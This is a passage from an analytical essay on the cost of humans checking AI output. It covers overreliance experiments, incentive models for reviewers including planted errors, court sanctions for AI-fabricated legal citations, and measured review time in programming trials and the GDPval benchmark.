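Confidence ratings from the second experiment suggest why. Participants with AI and stakes rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100, although only 17% of their answers were correct. With a 73.5% chance of being right, they would have gained almost 5 cents on average by answering, so they may have weighed the payoffs sensibly but badly overestimated the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on this AI cannot count as sensible delegation, since its answers were usually wrong. But the participants did not know that, and many would have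 been used to chatbots that are usually right.

The experiment also did not vary how hard the advice was to check or record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere. It shows that people respond to stakes, but not whether they do so by checking the advice.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) measured checking in an experiment that varied how an AI system displayed its uncertainty. With no uncertainty display, people checked wrong answers about as often as correct ones. When the display rated uncertainty at the level of relations, people averaged 0.34 web searches for wrong answers and 0.16 for correct ones. A display rating the whole output also led people to check wrong answers more than correct ones, but one rating individual tokens (words or parts of words) did not. The two displays that had this effect gave people some idea of which answers were more likely to be wrong.

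### Weighing costs, or misplaced trust and inattention

The rival explanation is that people who accept a wrong answer have usually not weighed whether to check it, and adopt it as their own because it arrives quickly, reads fluently and sounds authoritative. Shaw and Nave (2026) call this cognitive surrender in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They gave 1,372 people reasoning problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer, and let some participants consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some problems and wrong on others.

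In the first of three experiments, people were 25 percentage points more accurate with a chatbot than without one when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors. In the third experiment, payment and feedback on each problem improved performance, but a wrong chatbot still reduced accuracy.

Shaw and Nave treat the persistence of the effect as evidence of surrender, but cost-weighing predicts only that payment will reduce overreliance, not eliminate it. They also found more surrender among people who trusted AI more and who were less inclined to effortful thinking. Both accounts predict this, since a person who dislikes thinking hard finds every check more burdensome.

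A reviewer can also weigh costs and still trust the work too much. Lijo's AI reviewer did the arithmetic in its instructions but used a false error rate, and its record looks just like that of a reviewer who trusted blindly. Lijo points out a similar ambiguity in a well-known experiment on consultants, who worked faster with GPT-4 but made more mistakes on a task chosen to be hard for it. The consultants may have overestimated the model, or they may have known its limits and decided that a mistake in an experiment would do little harm.

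Most of the other findings are just as ambiguous. People relied on the AI more in larger mazes, which could reflect the effort of checking, but some may have tried to solve the maze, failed and then used the AI's suggestion. Easily visible errors make checking easier, but even someone who is hardly paying attention can notice them. Uncertainty displays may work by lowering trust or by showing people where a check is worth the effort.

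Some results help distinguish between the theories. The payment effects in the maze and film experiments count against a fixed bias, because the AI's answers were the same at both levels of pay. These effects do not show that people weigh costs, since money may simply make them more attentive. The written turns count against the theory that any explanation makes people trust an AI more, because participants who saw them relied on the AI no more than those who saw no explanation. The maze experiments provide little evidence about other kinds of trust, because Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately presented the AI neutrally, giving it no name, calling its answers "suggestions" and not stating its accuracy.

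Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave participants long answers written by GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. Afterwards, participants were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. This is the most difficult result for a pure cost account, which can explain why a person skips a check but not why a person does the research and becomes surer of a mistake. Confirmation bias can explain it, if people look for evidence that the AI is right. A lack of expertise can too, because the questions were outside the participants' fields and they may not have recognized evidence against an answer.

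Recchia and colleagues also ran an experiment in which half of the participants read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before questioning the model. These participants had more to read but did better on the questions where the model was wrong. Confirmation bias predicts that improvement better than cost-weighing does. However, the arguments gave no overall advantage.

A clearer test would give human reviewers real checking to do and independently vary the error rate they are told, the cost of a mistake and the time each check takes. It would also record what they looked at and what they believed afterwards. Reviewers who weigh costs should respond to all three variables. Inattentive reviewers might respond to the cost of a mistake but ignore the stated error rate, and reviewers with a confirmation bias would look at the evidence and still approve the error.

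Colleagues' behavior might matter too. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulated 400 agents who repeatedly chose between doing a task alone, accepting an AI answer and checking it. An index of overreliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51 when agents could see others accepting answers unchecked and this made them more inclined to do the same. The agents weigh costs because Biswas programmed them to, so the simulation is not evidence that people do. It does include a plausible way for sensible choices to lead to misplaced trust. Agents learn the AI's true quality only by checking, and unchecked answers tend to look better than they are, so agents who stop checking may not notice when the AI is doing badly.

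## Why would an employee check less than the employer wants?

A reviewer who correctly weighs the effort of checking against the harm from missed defects can still check too little for the employer, because other people usually bear most of that harm. In the earlier example, finding a defect takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten and missing it wastes 600. If the reviewer bears only 30 of those 600 minutes, and colleagues and customers bear the rest, the reviewer's break-even error rate is 5/(30 − 10), or 25%, while the firm's is 0.85%.

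If 10% of drafts are wrong, this reviewer checks nothing, because skipping the check loses the reviewer an average of three minutes per draft, while the 12.3-minute check the firm would prefer loses them 13.5. Without any checking, the firm loses an average of 60 minutes per draft, compared with about 18 if the reviewer did the check it prefers.

These figures and those in the table are illustrative. In the table, the reviewer's share of the loss varies while the error rate stays at 10%. The firm's cost includes the reviewer's time.

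| Loss borne by the reviewer | Reviewer's break-even error rate | Checking time | Escaped defects per 1,000 drafts | Firm's average cost per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 25% | none | 100 | 60.0 min |
| 60 min | 10% | none | 100 | 60.0 min |
| 120 min | 4.5% | 3.9 min | 45 | 31.8 min |
| 300 min | 1.7% | 8.8 min | 17 | 20.0 min |
| 600 min | 0.85% | 12.3 min | 8.5 | 18.3 min |

Doubling the reviewer's share of the loss from 30 minutes to 60 has no effect, because even the first minute of checking is still not worthwhile for the reviewer. Once the share is large enough to make checking worthwhile, the first increases bring most of the benefit. When the reviewer bears half the loss instead of all of it, the firm loses less than two extra minutes per draft.

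The example assumes that the reviewer personally gives up something for every minute of checking. That fits an employee with a quota or a deadline. An employee who is paid by the hour and has little else to do might check for longer than the firm wants, and so might one who expects to be fired over a single mistake.

### Doing the task, checking the AI or trusting it

The reviewer in this example already has a draft. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi model an earlier decision. A worker chooses whether to do a task by hand or give it to an AI, and how hard to check the AI's answer, then redoes the task if the check finds an error. The worker and the employer both gain when the task succeeds and lose when it fails, but the employer has more at stake and bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort.

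Workers in the model differ in how easily they do the task and how well they spot AI errors. These two abilities determine whether a worker does best by doing the task by hand, delegating it to the AI and checking the output, or delegating it without checking.

In the paper's numerical example, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks by hand and the AI at 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12. Doing a task by hand takes the worker up to 5 units of effort, and the employer bears 30% of that effort.

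If a worker is so bad at spotting errors that checking is never worth the effort, the choice is between working by hand, which gives the worker 4.5 minus the effort, and passing on the AI's answer unchecked, which gives 3.1. The worker will do the task by hand if it takes less than 1.4 units of effort and delegate it otherwise. A worker who needs 1.3 units and one who needs 1.5 are almost equally efficient, but the first is worth 7.1 to the employer and the second only 4.9.

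The change is abrupt because payoffs in the model are proportional to the share of tasks delegated. If delegating one task is slightly better than doing it, delegating all of them is better still. When the paper adds a cost that grows faster as the worker delegates more, some workers delegate only part of their work, and the change becomes gradual.

Small differences in checking ability can also cause a jump. A worker who needs 1 unit of effort works by hand until their checking ability passes a certain level, then delegates everything and checks hard enough to catch about 35% of the AI's errors. At that point, the success rate falls from 75% to 74% and the worker's value to the employer falls from 7.2 to 7.0, so becoming a better checker makes the worker slightly less valuable, though further improvement reverses this. Workers who delegate in any case show no such jump. Their checking starts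 at zero and increases gradually with ability, much as checking time does in Lijo's formula.

A better AI can also leave the employer worse off. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, a worker who needs 1 unit of effort and cannot check switches to delegating, and the employer's payoff drops from 7.2 to 6.2. Once the AI succeeds more than about 74% of the time, the employer is better off than before, even with no checking.

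Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi also show how to estimate the model's quantities from real data, using a clinician who diagnosed 38 radiology cases. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 cases (45%) when working alone and 15 (39%) with AI, and took about a third less time with AI. The model would predict this pattern for a weak checker, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance. They offer the example as an illustration, not as a test of the model.

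If the employer can observe checking, it can pay workers directly for doing it, and in the model this leads more workers to check. Often, though, the employer sees only an approved output and has to pay for results.

### Why vigilance gets more expensive as AI improves

According to a summary in Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's magazine, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the school argue that paying for results becomes more expensive as AI gets better. When AI errors are rare, reviewers have to put effort into checking outputs that are almost always right, and the pay needed to keep them doing it rises sharply. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

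The checking formula gives the same result. A reviewer starts checking only if they would personally lose more than R + κ/q from a missed defect. With the numbers used above, this threshold is 60 minutes when 10% of drafts are wrong, 510 minutes when 1% are, and 5,010 minutes when 0.1% are.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. A worker receives an AI's answer, puts unobserved effort into correcting it, and is paid according to whether the final answers are right. Extra effort changes the final answer only when the AI was wrong, so its value to the worker shrinks in proportion to the AI's error rate, q. If the employer pays a fixed bonus per correct answer, average pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/q to sustain any given level of effort. Paying for correct answers in a random spot check has the same weakness, since most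 sampled answers will be right whether or not the worker looked at them.

Suppose the firm wants an employee to spend five minutes checking each AI draft, which finds 63% of defects. Ignoring repair time, the firm would have to offer about 136 minutes' pay for every correct draft if 10% of the AI's drafts are wrong, and 1,359 minutes' pay if 1% are. It would pay nearly all of that money for drafts that were already correct before the check.

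A cleverer scheme, such as a bonus that the firm pays only if a whole batch is right, might be cheaper. Yin and colleagues prove a weaker result that covers all pay rules based on accuracy. If the worker values every extra dollar equally, average pay must rise at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/q, where q is the error rate. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/q rises a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples. The pay needed still has no upper limit, but the theorem does not show that it must rise quickly.

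The paradox also depends on Yin and colleagues' assumption that pay is never negative, which means the employer cannot fine anyone. At an error rate of 0.1%, a fine of slightly more than 5,010 minutes' pay, or about two weeks' wages, for each escaped defect would be just enough to make the first moments of checking worthwhile for a reviewer. Because defects are so rare, the fines would average only about five minutes' pay per draft. Few employees would accept such a contract, although the risk of being fired may have a similar effect.

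The firm could also pay a bounty for each AI error the reviewer corrects, and nothing for drafts that were already right. The theorems don't cover this scheme, since they apply only to pay based on whether the final answer is right. In the five-minute example, bounties would average 8.6 minutes' pay per draft at any error rate. But each bounty would have to be 1,359 minutes' pay at an error rate of 1%, and ten times that at 0.1%. The firm would also have to confirm that every correction fixed a real error. Reviewers who dislike risk would want even larger bounties, since they might go months without finding an error.

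Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, reach a similar conclusion from a different assumption, that AI makes passable work much easier but careful work only somewhat easier. Suppose careful work takes 10 units of effort and always succeeds, while passable work takes 6 and succeeds 60% of the time. A worker who is paid only for success will be careful if the pay is at least 10. If AI reduces the effort to 8 units for careful work and 2 for passable work, the pay has to be at least 15, even though careful work has become easier.

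The employer may offer a low-paid job that requires only minimal effort, even if careful work would create more value in total. The employee then checks little because the employer has decided not to pay for more. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes a related effect, in which AI raises an investment's chance of success when the worker shirks, so the employer must pay more to prevent shirking.

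These results are all theoretical, but they suggest that it matters how predictable an AI's errors are, as well as how common. Knowledge at Wharton reports that oversight costs less when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail, because they can concentrate on the outputs where a check has a reasonable chance of finding an error.

### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer deliberately show the worker a wrong AI answer in a random fraction ρ of tasks and pay a bonus if the worker corrects it. The worker cannot tell which answers are wrong without checking, so the reward for checking depends on ρ and the size of the bonus instead of on how often the AI fails. In the paper's simplest example, the worker's effort equals ρ multiplied by the value of the bonus.

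Suppose a firm plants errors in 5% of drafts and again wants a five-minute check. It would have to pay reviewers 272 minutes' wages for each planted error they find. They would find 63% of them, so the average cost would be 8.6 minutes' wages per draft, whether the AI errs on 10% of drafts or 0.1%. Bounties on real errors have the same average cost, but bounties on planted errors are smaller and more frequent, and the firm already knows which corrections are right.

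This works only if reviewers respond rationally to the bonus and know how often errors are planted. The planted errors must also look like the AI's real ones. An employer can easily create errors by altering correct answers, but these may not resemble the AI's own. If the employer plants transposed digits but the AI usually misreads contracts, reviewers will learn to look for transposed digits. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing past AI errors that people corrected, which avoids this problem but requires a large enough stock of them.

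The employer must also know the right answer to every planted task. This is easy for labelled images but hard for a strategy memo, where experts may disagree about what counts as an error. Before anybody uses the draft, someone has to remove any planted errors that reviewers missed.

In tests, the method reduced the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80% on data from a post-election survey and about 70% on data from a study of proteins. The tests involved no real workers. Yin and colleagues assumed that all workers are alike, that a worker's chance of catching an error equals their effort, and that the cost of effort is half the square of that effort. The savings therefore show what the method could achieve if people behaved as assumed.

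### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Dell'Acqua, is the best-known experiment on whether people check less when AI is better. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications and decided which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so each applicant had a real test score to compare with the recruiter's decision. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

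Some recruiters worked alone, and the others received recommendations from one of three AIs, which were right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. The instructions stated the AI's accuracy, and recruiters practiced with it on eight applications with feedback. The table covers the last 32 applications and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figure for each AI is the average for recruiters who worked alone plus that AI's estimated effect.

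| Recruiter's assistance | Correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20.2 sec |
| AI that is right 75% of the time | 75.4% | 30.2 sec |
| AI that is right 85% of the time | 74.4% | 18.8 sec |
| AI that is always right | 84.8% | 18.8 sec |

Recruiters with the 85% AI followed its advice more often than those with the 75% AI (about 74% of the time against 53%) and spent much less time on each application. Dell'Acqua concludes that the better AI made them less attentive. The difference in time is statistically clear, but recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI. The 75% group was the unusual one, taking ten seconds longer. The number of clicks, Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, did not differ clearly between the 85% and 75% groups.

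The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weaker. The gap of one percentage point could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also used a ten-point scale that gave more credit for confident correct decisions. On that scale the gap was about 0.2 points, which was close to the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

Recruiters using the AI that was 85% accurate were right about 74% of the time. They would have been right 85% of the time, with no effort, if they had accepted every recommendation, so they must have overruled more good recommendations than bad ones. An employer who knew the AI's accuracy would have wanted them to check less, or at least overrule it less. The experiment shows that people may spend less time when an AI is better, but it is poor evidence that they should have spent more.

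Dell'Acqua's theory predicts that a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions, but it assumes that a person who makes an effort always decides correctly. Recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time. Dell'Acqua notes that the same tension would remain if effort helped without guaranteeing a correct decision. But effort would have to help enough to improve on the AI's decisions, and in this experiment it made them worse when the AI was 85% accurate.

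Some retellings of the experiment overstate its results. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* as claiming that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. In Dell'Acqua's data, the recruiters with high-quality AI did about two percentage points better, though the difference is not statistically significant.

In other experiments, people have also given AI too little weight. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists by Alex Moehring and collaborators. The radiologists did about as well with an AI tool as without it, although the tool alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of them. They relied too much on their own judgment and treated the AI's opinion as independent of theirs, even though both came largely from the same information.

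Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people in an online fact-checking experiment made less effort when the AI was confident, as the economic models predict, but also responded too little to its predictions. A manager who saw only the fall in effort would not know whether more effort would have helped.

### When rare errors are worth missing

Rare errors may also be harder to notice. In studies of visual search, people looking for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage scans, miss a larger share of them than people looking for common ones. They tend to give up sooner on each image, and they become more willing to decide that nothing is there.

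A reviewer who follows the checking formula would show the same pattern. In the ten-hour example, the best policy catches 91.5% of defects when 10% of drafts are wrong, but only about 15% when 1% are. So a higher miss rate does not by itself show poor judgment, and neither does less thorough review at a firm whose AI has improved. It would be a sign of poor judgment if people kept missing rare defects they knew were extremely costly, or if they missed rare defects while spending as long on review as before.

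The conflict between reviewer and employer also matters less as errors become rarer, provided each error still wastes the same amount of time. A reviewer who bears 30 of the 600 minutes lost to an error never checks when the error rate is below 25%. Compared with the checking the firm would prefer, this loses the firm about 42 minutes per draft when 10% of drafts are wrong, 16 minutes at 5%, 2.5 minutes at 2% and four seconds at 1%. At 1%, the reviewer would need a stake of 510 minutes to start checking, but the firm has almost no reason to provide it. Below 0.85%, checking isn't worth the time for either of them.

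If a missed defect instead loses the firm 1,000 hours, skipping the check at a 1% error rate loses it an average of 600 minutes per draft. A 24-minute check would reduce the total loss, including the time spent checking, to about 29 minutes. The reviewer's incentive stays the same, because it depends on the reviewer's own share of the loss. The contracting paradox is therefore most serious for work where errors are rare but cause very large losses. For ordinary work, Knowledge at Wharton lists relying entirely on the AI and accepting occasional failures as one choice a rational manager might make.

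### When a court fines the person who skipped the check

A lawyer who files fabricated citations shifts work onto opponents and judges, but a fine can return some of that cost to the lawyer.

Recent cases show how large the penalties can be. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware federal magistrate judge found that three attorneys had broken professional rules over AI-generated authorities in a brief, and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in a Massachusetts insurance dispute barred a California attorney from representing the plaintiffs and ordered the attorney to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs. Both judges took account of who had done what,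 and the second penalty also compensated some of the people who had done the extra work.

Whether a fine makes checking worthwhile depends on how likely the fine is. For a lawyer who bills $300 an hour, a $3,000 fine equals ten hours' work, the same as the 600-minute loss in the earlier example. If every filing with a fabricated citation led to that fine, a lawyer with the same search and repair times should check whenever more than 0.85% of filings would contain one. If only one in ten led to a fine, the expected penalty would be 60 minutes and the threshold would rise to 10%. Damage to the lawyer's reputation would lower the threshold again.

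Fines may also encourage only the easiest checks. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that some quotations in a court filing did not exist. In correcting the filing, the lawyer removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The cases were real, so a database lookup would not have exposed the problem. The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500 personally. It did not sanction the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

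The most widely used count of such cases is the legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database, which contained 2,334 by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first eight weeks of the fourth. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate British count by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

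Charlotin attributes most of the fall during 2026 to better AI models and tools, which would reduce the count even if no lawyer had changed any habits. This is plausible, although Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, from late 2025, produced more bad citations than a model from mid-2024. The fall is also consistent with sanctions making lawyers more careful. Courts have been changing their rules too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new requirement to verify that the authorities cited in filings exist and are accurately cited. A rule like that could increase checking even if no one is fined.

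The counts also depend on whether anyone notices the errors. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database covers court decisions, not the larger number of fake citations in filings. A false citation enters the database only if somebody spots it, a judge writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. Decisions also come after the filings they discuss, and some from recent months may still be missing, so part of the latest fall may disappear as the database catches up. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI in each quarter. If that number rose, the share of those filings with fabricated citations fell faster than the count.

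Measuring deterrence would require checking the citations in a random sample of filings, including those that no judge has complained about, and comparing each court's filings from before and after it began to impose sanctions. Researchers have already done the first part for science. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were hallucinated. Journals and preprint sites had caught only a fraction of them. A count of papers that editors had publicly criticised, the nearest equivalent of Charlotin's database, would have missed most of them.

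## How much working time does checking take?

The 12.3-minute check in the earlier examples comes from a formula. Measuring how long people spend checking AI output at work is difficult, because reading and thinking leave little trace on a computer. Most of the time lost to a careless check may also come weeks later, after researchers have stopped measuring. Researchers have labelled screen recordings by activity, analysed software logs, run timed trials and asked people for estimates, mostly with programmers.

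### Screen recordings of programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run in early 2025 by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. METR recorded the screens of 16 experienced developers as they worked on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks averaged two hours and took 19% longer when AI was available.

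METR's researchers labelled 143 hours of video by activity, in steps of about ten seconds. In the 44 usable recordings of tasks where developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, or about 11 minutes of a two-hour task. Waiting for the AI took another 4%.

Reviewing alone does not explain the slowdown. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, reviewing takes about 11 minutes (9% of 119) and waiting adds another five. AI also reduced the share of time developers spent writing code and looking things up, which should have offset some of the added time. The recordings show that developers also spent time writing prompts and were idle somewhat more often.

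The 9% figure may be too low, because the researchers could label only what they saw on the screen. Testing and debugging was a separate category, so a developer who ran AI-written code to see whether it worked may have been checking it without being counted in the 9%. Someone who read a screenful of code without scrolling could have looked idle.

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) had 21 programmers label their own recordings instead. Each programmer spent about 12 minutes on a set task using the 2022 version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code whenever they paused, then watched the video and labeled what they had been doing in each segment. Thinking about and verifying suggestions took 22.4% of the session, more than any other activity, while writing new code took 14%. Verifying and editing suggestions together took 34.3%.

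The 34.3% share is almost four times as high as in METR's trial, but it amounts to only about four minutes of a 12-minute session, compared with 11 minutes of a two-hour task for METR's developers. The working conditions also differed. Copilot kept offering suggestions whether or not the programmers wanted them, and 11 of the 21 had never used it before. METR's developers could ignore the AI, and did so in about one in six of the labelled recordings.

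Neither figure applies to programming in late 2026. A coding agent can now write a whole change while the developer does something else, so the developer may have much more code to read at once and less to write. The recordings are still useful because they show what simpler measurements leave out.

### What software logs leave out

Copilot's log recorded when a suggestion appeared and when the programmer accepted or rejected it. The time between the two misses some of the checking, because programmers often accept code first and check it afterwards. Some want to see it with colour highlighting, and others need the next few lines to make sense of it.

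When programmers accepted a suggestion and put off checking it, they took an average of 3.25 seconds to accept. The average rose to 15.21 seconds when Mozannar and colleagues included the later checking. The programmers then edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had verified before accepting. A quick acceptance in a log can therefore mean that the programmer has not checked the suggestion yet.

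Logs from coding agents have a similar gap. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. It estimated working time by counting each ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message. If a developer types a message at 10:05, reads the agent's changes and types again at 10:35, the 20 minutes from 10:10 to 10:30 are not counted. A developer who types one short message and then goes to lunch is counted as working for ten minutes.

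METR compared these times with an AI model's estimates of how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, depending on the person. METR calls this a soft upper bound, partly because people use agents where they expect them to help and take on less valuable tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

The method also counts work with unnoticed defects as finished, because METR told the AI model to treat a task as successful if the user moved on without complaint. The model assessed each transcript separately, so it could miss that a later session had undone the work of an earlier one. A developer who never checked anything could score very well on this measure, at least until the agent's mistakes began to interrupt other work.

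Records of pull requests contain even less about checking. The research institute Epoch AI used them to estimate the effort behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The institute divided the working hours for each pull request evenly among the days when contributors appeared to be active, based on when they saved code to the project. A day that someone spent only reading the code would leave no such record. Epoch AI had no record of actual hours to test its approximation against.

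### Timed trials with newer AI

A timed trial can include reading and thinking that leave no trace in a log. It measures whether the whole task takes less time, so it does not have to separate checking from the rest of the work. Developers in METR's trials report their own times, though in the 2025 trial the researchers could compare many of these reports with the recordings.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

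| Trial and developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero effect, but METR thinks AI probably sped up the developers, and by more than these estimates suggest. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without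 AI.

Agents also made the timing less reliable. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some found it hard to say how long each task had taken. A developer who switches between three agents and reads a few lines from each has the same trouble saying how much time they spent checking any one agent's work.

Even an accurately timed trial can give more than one estimate of AI's effect on working time. Lijo reanalysed the early-2025 data and found that AI lengthened a typical task by 19% but increased total hours by 24%, because times varied more with AI and the very long tasks added a lot to the total. No developer did the same task both with and without AI, so the share of tasks on which it saved time is also uncertain and could be anywhere from 3% to 82%.

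METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot for a different kind of trial, in which everyone did the same task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes (further trains) an AI model. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

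Giving everyone the same task prevents developers from holding back tasks they would hate to do by hand. But nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so the pilot measures the gain from a better model, not from using AI at all. The task is also unusually easy to check, because anyone can run the program and time it, so the gain may be smaller on other work.

### What people report

People's estimates of the time AI saves them have been far from the measurements. The developers in METR's first trial expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had shortened them by 20%, but it had made them 19% longer.

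METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly in February to April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median increase in the value of their work was only 1.4-fold to twofold, depending on how the question was worded. METR expected the speed estimates to be higher than the value estimates, since people also use AI for quick extras, such as dashboards, that they would never have built by hand. It also suspects that some of the highest value estimates are exaggerated. METR could check public work for two of the seven most extreme cases, and found no sign of such a large increase in either.

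Surveys are more useful for learning what kind of checking people do. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 accounts by researchers who had used AI to write code, each describing one recent task. Running the code was mentioned in 52.8% of the accounts, automated tests in only 3%, and review by another person in 2%. The true shares may be higher, since people don't always write down everything they did. The accounts also don't record how long checking took, and running a program once takes far less time than working out whether its answer is right.

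### Why review limits the speedup

Review time limits how much AI can speed up a task. In OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, an expert takes an average of 404 minutes to do a task by hand, according to Lijo. OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 produces a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and an expert needs 109 minutes to review it.

If someone reviews every draft, each task would still take 109 minutes of review even if the model were instantaneous and never made a mistake, so the speedup could not exceed 404/109, or about 3.7. The part of a job that does not get faster limits the speedup of the whole job, a principle known in computing as Amdahl's law.

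GPT-5 was not close to that limit, because many of its drafts were not good enough. Graders preferred its work to the expert's 39% of the time, and the table uses that figure as the share of drafts the reviewer accepts.

| What happens | Average time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| The expert does the task by hand | 404 min | 1.0 |
| The expert reviews one draft and redoes the task if it fails | 360 min | 1.1 |
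| The expert reviews new drafts until one passes | 291 min | 1.4 |
| Every draft passes review | 113.5 min | 3.6 |
| Every draft passes review and the model is instantaneous | 109 min | 3.7 |
| Nobody reviews the draft | 4.5 min | 90 |

OpenAI said in its announcement that frontier models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. That is close to the figure in the last row, which counts only the model's time.

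The second row shows how easily review can use up the time saved. Reviewing one draft takes 113.5 minutes including the model's time, or 28% of the time needed to do the task by hand. An expert who reviews one draft and redoes the task by hand if it fails therefore saves time on average only if more than 28% of drafts pass. At a pass rate of 39%, the expert saves an average of 44 minutes out of 404.

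The true speedup with GPT-5 was probably higher than 1.1, because an expert might accept a draft slightly worse than their own work, or repair a bad one in ten minutes instead of starting again. Lijo puts the speedup between 1.1 and 3.6, depending on how much repair the failed drafts need. Today's models are much better than GPT-5, which should move the speedup toward the upper end, but it cannot pass the limit unless review gets faster.

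Making the model faster barely helps. If every draft passed, halving the time GPT-5 takes to write one would raise the speedup only from 3.56 to 3.63, while halving the review time would raise it to 6.8. Even if the model were instantaneous, a tenfold speedup would require an expert to finish reviewing in about 40 minutes.

Lijo uses the 109 minutes that GDPval's graders took as a stand-in for the time a reviewer would take at work. But a grader has to judge how good the work is, while a reviewer has to find its problems and may have to answer for any that are missed. A reviewer who knows the client might need less time than a grader, and one who must trace every figure to its source might need more. If an ordinary review took only 50 minutes, the ceiling would be about eight. The calculation also leaves out the time to write instructions for the model, and including it would lower the ceiling.

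GDPval's calculation assumes that reviewers catch every failure. In practice, they would miss some, and the table doesn't include the time people would later spend dealing with them.

### Pricing the errors that get through

None of the timings so far include all the time spent later on fixing errors. METR's first trial came closest, because it recorded how long developers spent fixing a pull request after another person had reviewed it. Lijo calculates that this averaged 14.9 minutes on tasks where developers could use AI and 9.7 minutes on the others. The difference could be due to chance. The figures also cover only defects that a reviewer caught, so they exclude time spent on any bug that surfaced in a later release. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, reports that in records from 22,000 developers at software firms, review time, bugs and incidents grew several times faster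 than individual output.

A trial could measure escaped defects by having an independent expert audit the finished work from both groups, without knowing who had used AI. Pricing those defects is harder, because the downstream cost varies so much. Lijo's solution is to calculate how costly an escaped defect would have to be for the AI to stop being worthwhile. This is the break-even defect cost:

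minutes saved per task ÷ additional escaped defects per task

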